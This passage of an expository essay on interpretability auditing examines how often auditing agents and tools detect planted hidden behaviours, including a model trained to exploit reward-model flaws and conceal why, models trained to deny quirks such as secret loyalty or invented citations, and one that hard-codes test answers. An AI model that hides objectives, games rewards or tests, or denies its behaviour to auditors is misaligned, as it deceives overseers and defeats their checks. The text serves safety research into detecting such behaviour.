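In the emotion search, for example, researchers could add a weak artificial direction for the character's emotion at every token, then repeat the whole procedure, including the check on natural documents. If the procedure recovered the artificial direction in 19 of 20 attempts, the original null result would be strong evidence against a similar linear direction. The null result would still be weak evidence against the model storing the emotion in keys and values, which would need a separate control.

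Most positive controls so far use planted behaviours. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. That suggests a detection rate of 75 per cent, but with only four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 per cent.

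Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of this model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws. Reward models score a language model's replies during training. The model's training data included invented documents about a research paper on these flaws, attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 kinds of reply that reward models supposedly score more highly, such as recipes with chocolate and answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to give 47 of these kinds of reply and to conceal why.

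An AI agent can play the same game many times, which gives a more precise success rate than four teams can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early agent won 42 per cent of its games. Another of their agents, which questions a model in hundreds of parallel conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the early agent could succeed in the hidden-objective game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one trained without the invented documents.

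In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game to see whether an agent could find the objective without that help. They used only general text to train a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew about the flaws in reward models as a documented phenomenon; noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. Another Claude model graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the grader's verdicts matched theirs on 22 reports.

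Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder gave no reliable benefit in any version of the game. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The new results aren't directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because the agent and its other tools had changed too.

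The gain is real, but when an agent misses the objective at least 85 per cent of the time, a failed search is very little evidence that the objective is absent. The detection rate may be even lower for an unknown objective. The natural language autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described many of the individual habits but never mentioned reward models. Researchers investigating a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The autoencoder was also initialised from the altered model, which had already been trained on the invented documents, so it started with some information about the answer even though its own training text didn't include them. This is realistic for an audit, since auditors could also initialise the autoencoder from the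 model under investigation.

More information can also make an agent do worse. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with access to the later stages mostly searched those, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to originate there.

### One detection rate or many?

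*AuditBench* tests whether detection rates carry over from one planted behaviour to another. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination, 56 in all. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

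Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The rate varied widely. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but on one set of models it noticed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 of 16, and an activation oracle raised it to 14 of 16.

The models' training mattered even more. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Tools that read or changed activations raised success on the first group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

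Sometimes the tool found the evidence but the agent didn't recognise it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. An audit's success therefore depends on both how often the tool surfaces the evidence and how often the agent recognises it. If the tool surfaces it 80 per cent of the time and the agent recognises it half of those times, the audit succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

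A behaviour equally strong in two models can still be much easier to find in one of them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They made further models by distillation, in which a new model learns the quirk from an altered model's replies.

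An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in the distilled ones. The rate was only 5.6 per cent for distilled copies of models trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are unnatural in style and leave traces that the tools detect. A distilled model learns from another model's ordinary replies, so it may not pick up those traces.

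The next table shows what one null result would mean at some of these measured rates. It starts from 50 per cent and assumes no false alarms, which is the assumption most favourable to the null result:

| Search | Detection rate | Probability after a null |
|---|---|---|
| Best *AuditBench* tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 12% |
| Activation oracle, directly trained quirks | 41.1% | 37% |
| Average *AuditBench* tool, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 44% |
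| Activation oracle, distilled quirks | 16.3% | 46% |
| Natural language autoencoder, hidden objective, no training data | 15% | 46% |

The tool in the first row has another model write many varied openings for the altered model to continue, and it doesn't read activations. It works so well in that row partly because the altered models learned from documents. To use any row for a new search, researchers would have to decide which planted case most resembles what they are looking for.

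### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow additional training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Behaviours that emerge during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Szablewski and colleagues tried to imitate such behaviours by rerunning one stage of a model's original training with altered data, and the resulting quirks were often among the hardest to find.

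Their best results also generally came from comparing the altered model with the original. That comparison isn't possible in the search for a persistent emotion, because there is no version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that differs only in lacking the emotional state.

In one respect, though, *AuditBench* may overstate how hard it is to find a natural representation. Its models learned to deny their behaviour when questioned, while nobody trained Claude to conceal how it represents a character's emotion. But this difference matters mainly to investigators who question the model, and much less to someone fitting a probe to its activations.

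*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measures of how realistic a planted behaviour is. In models trained on medical questions, these measures correlate with how easily auditors find the behaviour, but the study doesn't show that realism affects how easily they find it. It also warns that developers could optimise for the measures without making their models more realistic.

A more direct approach is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers. It made the error in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and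 "b". The misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

The researchers then showed another model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, although all three kinds had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours.

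Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by whether the relevant information stands out. In a model trained to keep a secret word, the word appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In the random-number example, the cause is already in the prompt. The tools' outputs almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

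So the experiment is better evidence about finding causes than about finding representations. A tool that reports "parameter names" and "wrong range" has detected two relevant things, even if it doesn't help predict what happens when the names change. The result still gives reason to doubt that a detection rate from planted cases transfers to natural ones, since the strategy that worked on planted cases may have nothing to detect in a natural one.

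Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the published examples in which natural language autoencoders had suggested explanations for natural behaviour, including the replies in Russian. They report that Claude Opus could guess the explanation in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the evidence that the tool can find things nobody would have thought of, though the explanations could still be correct.

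### Representations without a human concept

All of these positive controls plant something that people can name. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models also use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. For example, a direction might reliably affect a model's output even though every proposed description of it fits some cases and fails on others.

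They compare the lack of known examples to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we haven't found aliens in such a large universe. They answer that researchers have mostly looked for familiar things. Probes need labelled examples, and steering directions usually come from contrasts people chose. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether people can make sense of the results. The published findings are therefore a biased sample of what models represent.

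This is a fair account of the bias. By the calculation above, if a method almost never detects representations that humans have no name for, finding none barely changes the probability that they exist. It doesn't raise that probability either, so any reason to expect such representations has to come from somewhere else.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue by counting that if a network's activations can take any real value, some of its properties have no finite description. They define a property as any set of the network's possible internal states. Three neurons that are each either on or off have eight possible states and 2⁸ = 256 properties, most of them arbitrary, such as the set containing only the first, fourth and seventh states. With real-valued activations, the number of states is infinite, and by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of states than states. Finite descriptions can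 all go into a single numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically, but there are too many properties for such a list.

The proof is correct, but it also applies to a thermometer. A temperature can take infinitely many values, and there are more sets of these values than finite descriptions, yet a thermostat connected to the thermometer may only distinguish temperatures above 20 degrees from those below. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary and that it is an empirical question which ones a trained model represents.

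The argument is weaker than that concession suggests, because every distinction a real network computes has a finite description. The network's weights are a finite list of numbers with finite precision, and together with its program they specify everything it computes. For example, "the states in which this neuron exceeds 0.3" is a finite description, even if nobody knows what the neuron responds to.

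Pierucci and colleagues recognise that in real networks the gap becomes one of complexity, since most properties need impossibly long descriptions. But this limits the network too. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states, and describing an arbitrary set of those states takes about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ bits. A network with eight billion 16-bit weights can be described in only 128 billion bits, and specifying one distinction that it computes takes few more. Nearly all the properties in the argument are therefore too complex for the network to compute, as well as for us to describe. The serious possibility is that the network computes a distinction that we can specify exactly but that corresponds to nothing we understand.

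### The case from simple directions

The main evidence on the other side is the success of simple, familiar directions. Removing one sentiment direction made Pythia-2.8B much worse at classifying film reviews, and directions for refusal, truth and individual emotions also change what models write. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so human categories are among the most useful patterns for them to learn. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should produce a large overlap between human categories and the ones models learn.

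Some of this evidence doesn't depend on labels. K-means found a sentiment direction, and a sparse autoencoder found the circle of weekdays. If models organised text mainly by distinctions foreign to us, these methods should have found more structure that is stable but unintelligible to us. However, researchers had chosen sentiment-laden prompts for k-means, and researchers recognised the weekday circle among 1,000 groups of features, most of which they couldn't interpret in the same way.

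It also matters how much of a model's behaviour the familiar directions explain. If they explained all of it, nothing would be left for other representations to explain. The loss of effect on real reviews showed that they don't, but ordinary attributes, such as the target of the praise, could explain the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related concern that a model may hold information it can't put into words, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that other methods can detect. Once researchers have found such a trigger, though, they may be able to name it easily.

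### How to look for something without a name

Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first look for a structure in the activations, such as a direction or a curved surface, that recurs across prompts and datasets. They would then test whether it affects the output, and only afterwards ask whether any human concept describes it.

To test for an effect, researchers would steer the model along the structure, or replace its value with a suitable baseline, and measure some outcome. The outcome could be arbitrary, such as the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a", as long as the researchers fix it before the final test and run that test on new data. They would compare the effect with those of random directions and of other changes of the same size, to rule out a general disruption of the model.

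They suggest summarising the evidence with a Bayes factor:

BF₁₀ = P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀).

D is the data from the interventions and controls. Under H₀, the changes in the output come from context and general disturbance, while H₁ adds an effect specific to the candidate structure. A Bayes factor of 20 means the data are 20 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. This would be evidence that the structure affects the model's output, but it would not show whether humans have a concept for it.

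Researchers could also describe the structure's geometry without identifying what it represents. They could measure how many dimensions it occupies, which known representations lie near it, and whether it keeps its shape from layer to layer. If some operation on two structures reliably produces a third, they could test whether it also does so in new contexts.

The last criterion, that attempts to interpret the structure keep failing while its measured effects remain stable, is the hardest to apply. For example, someone who had found the Othello network's linear directions first, and had tried only "black" and "white" as labels, might have concluded that they matched no human concept, when the right labels were "mine" and "yours". A failure to find a concept is itself a null result, and how much it counts depends on how hard and how imaginatively people have looked.

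Researchers could test the proposed procedure with its own positive control. One team could train networks to use arbitrary rules that have no ordinary name, such as a fixed random division of 10,000 words into two groups, and a second team could search for the rules without knowing them. The fraction that the second team found would be a first estimate of the detection rate. This estimate might be too high for rules that a language model develops on its own, because a rule that training rewards directly may leave a clearer trace.
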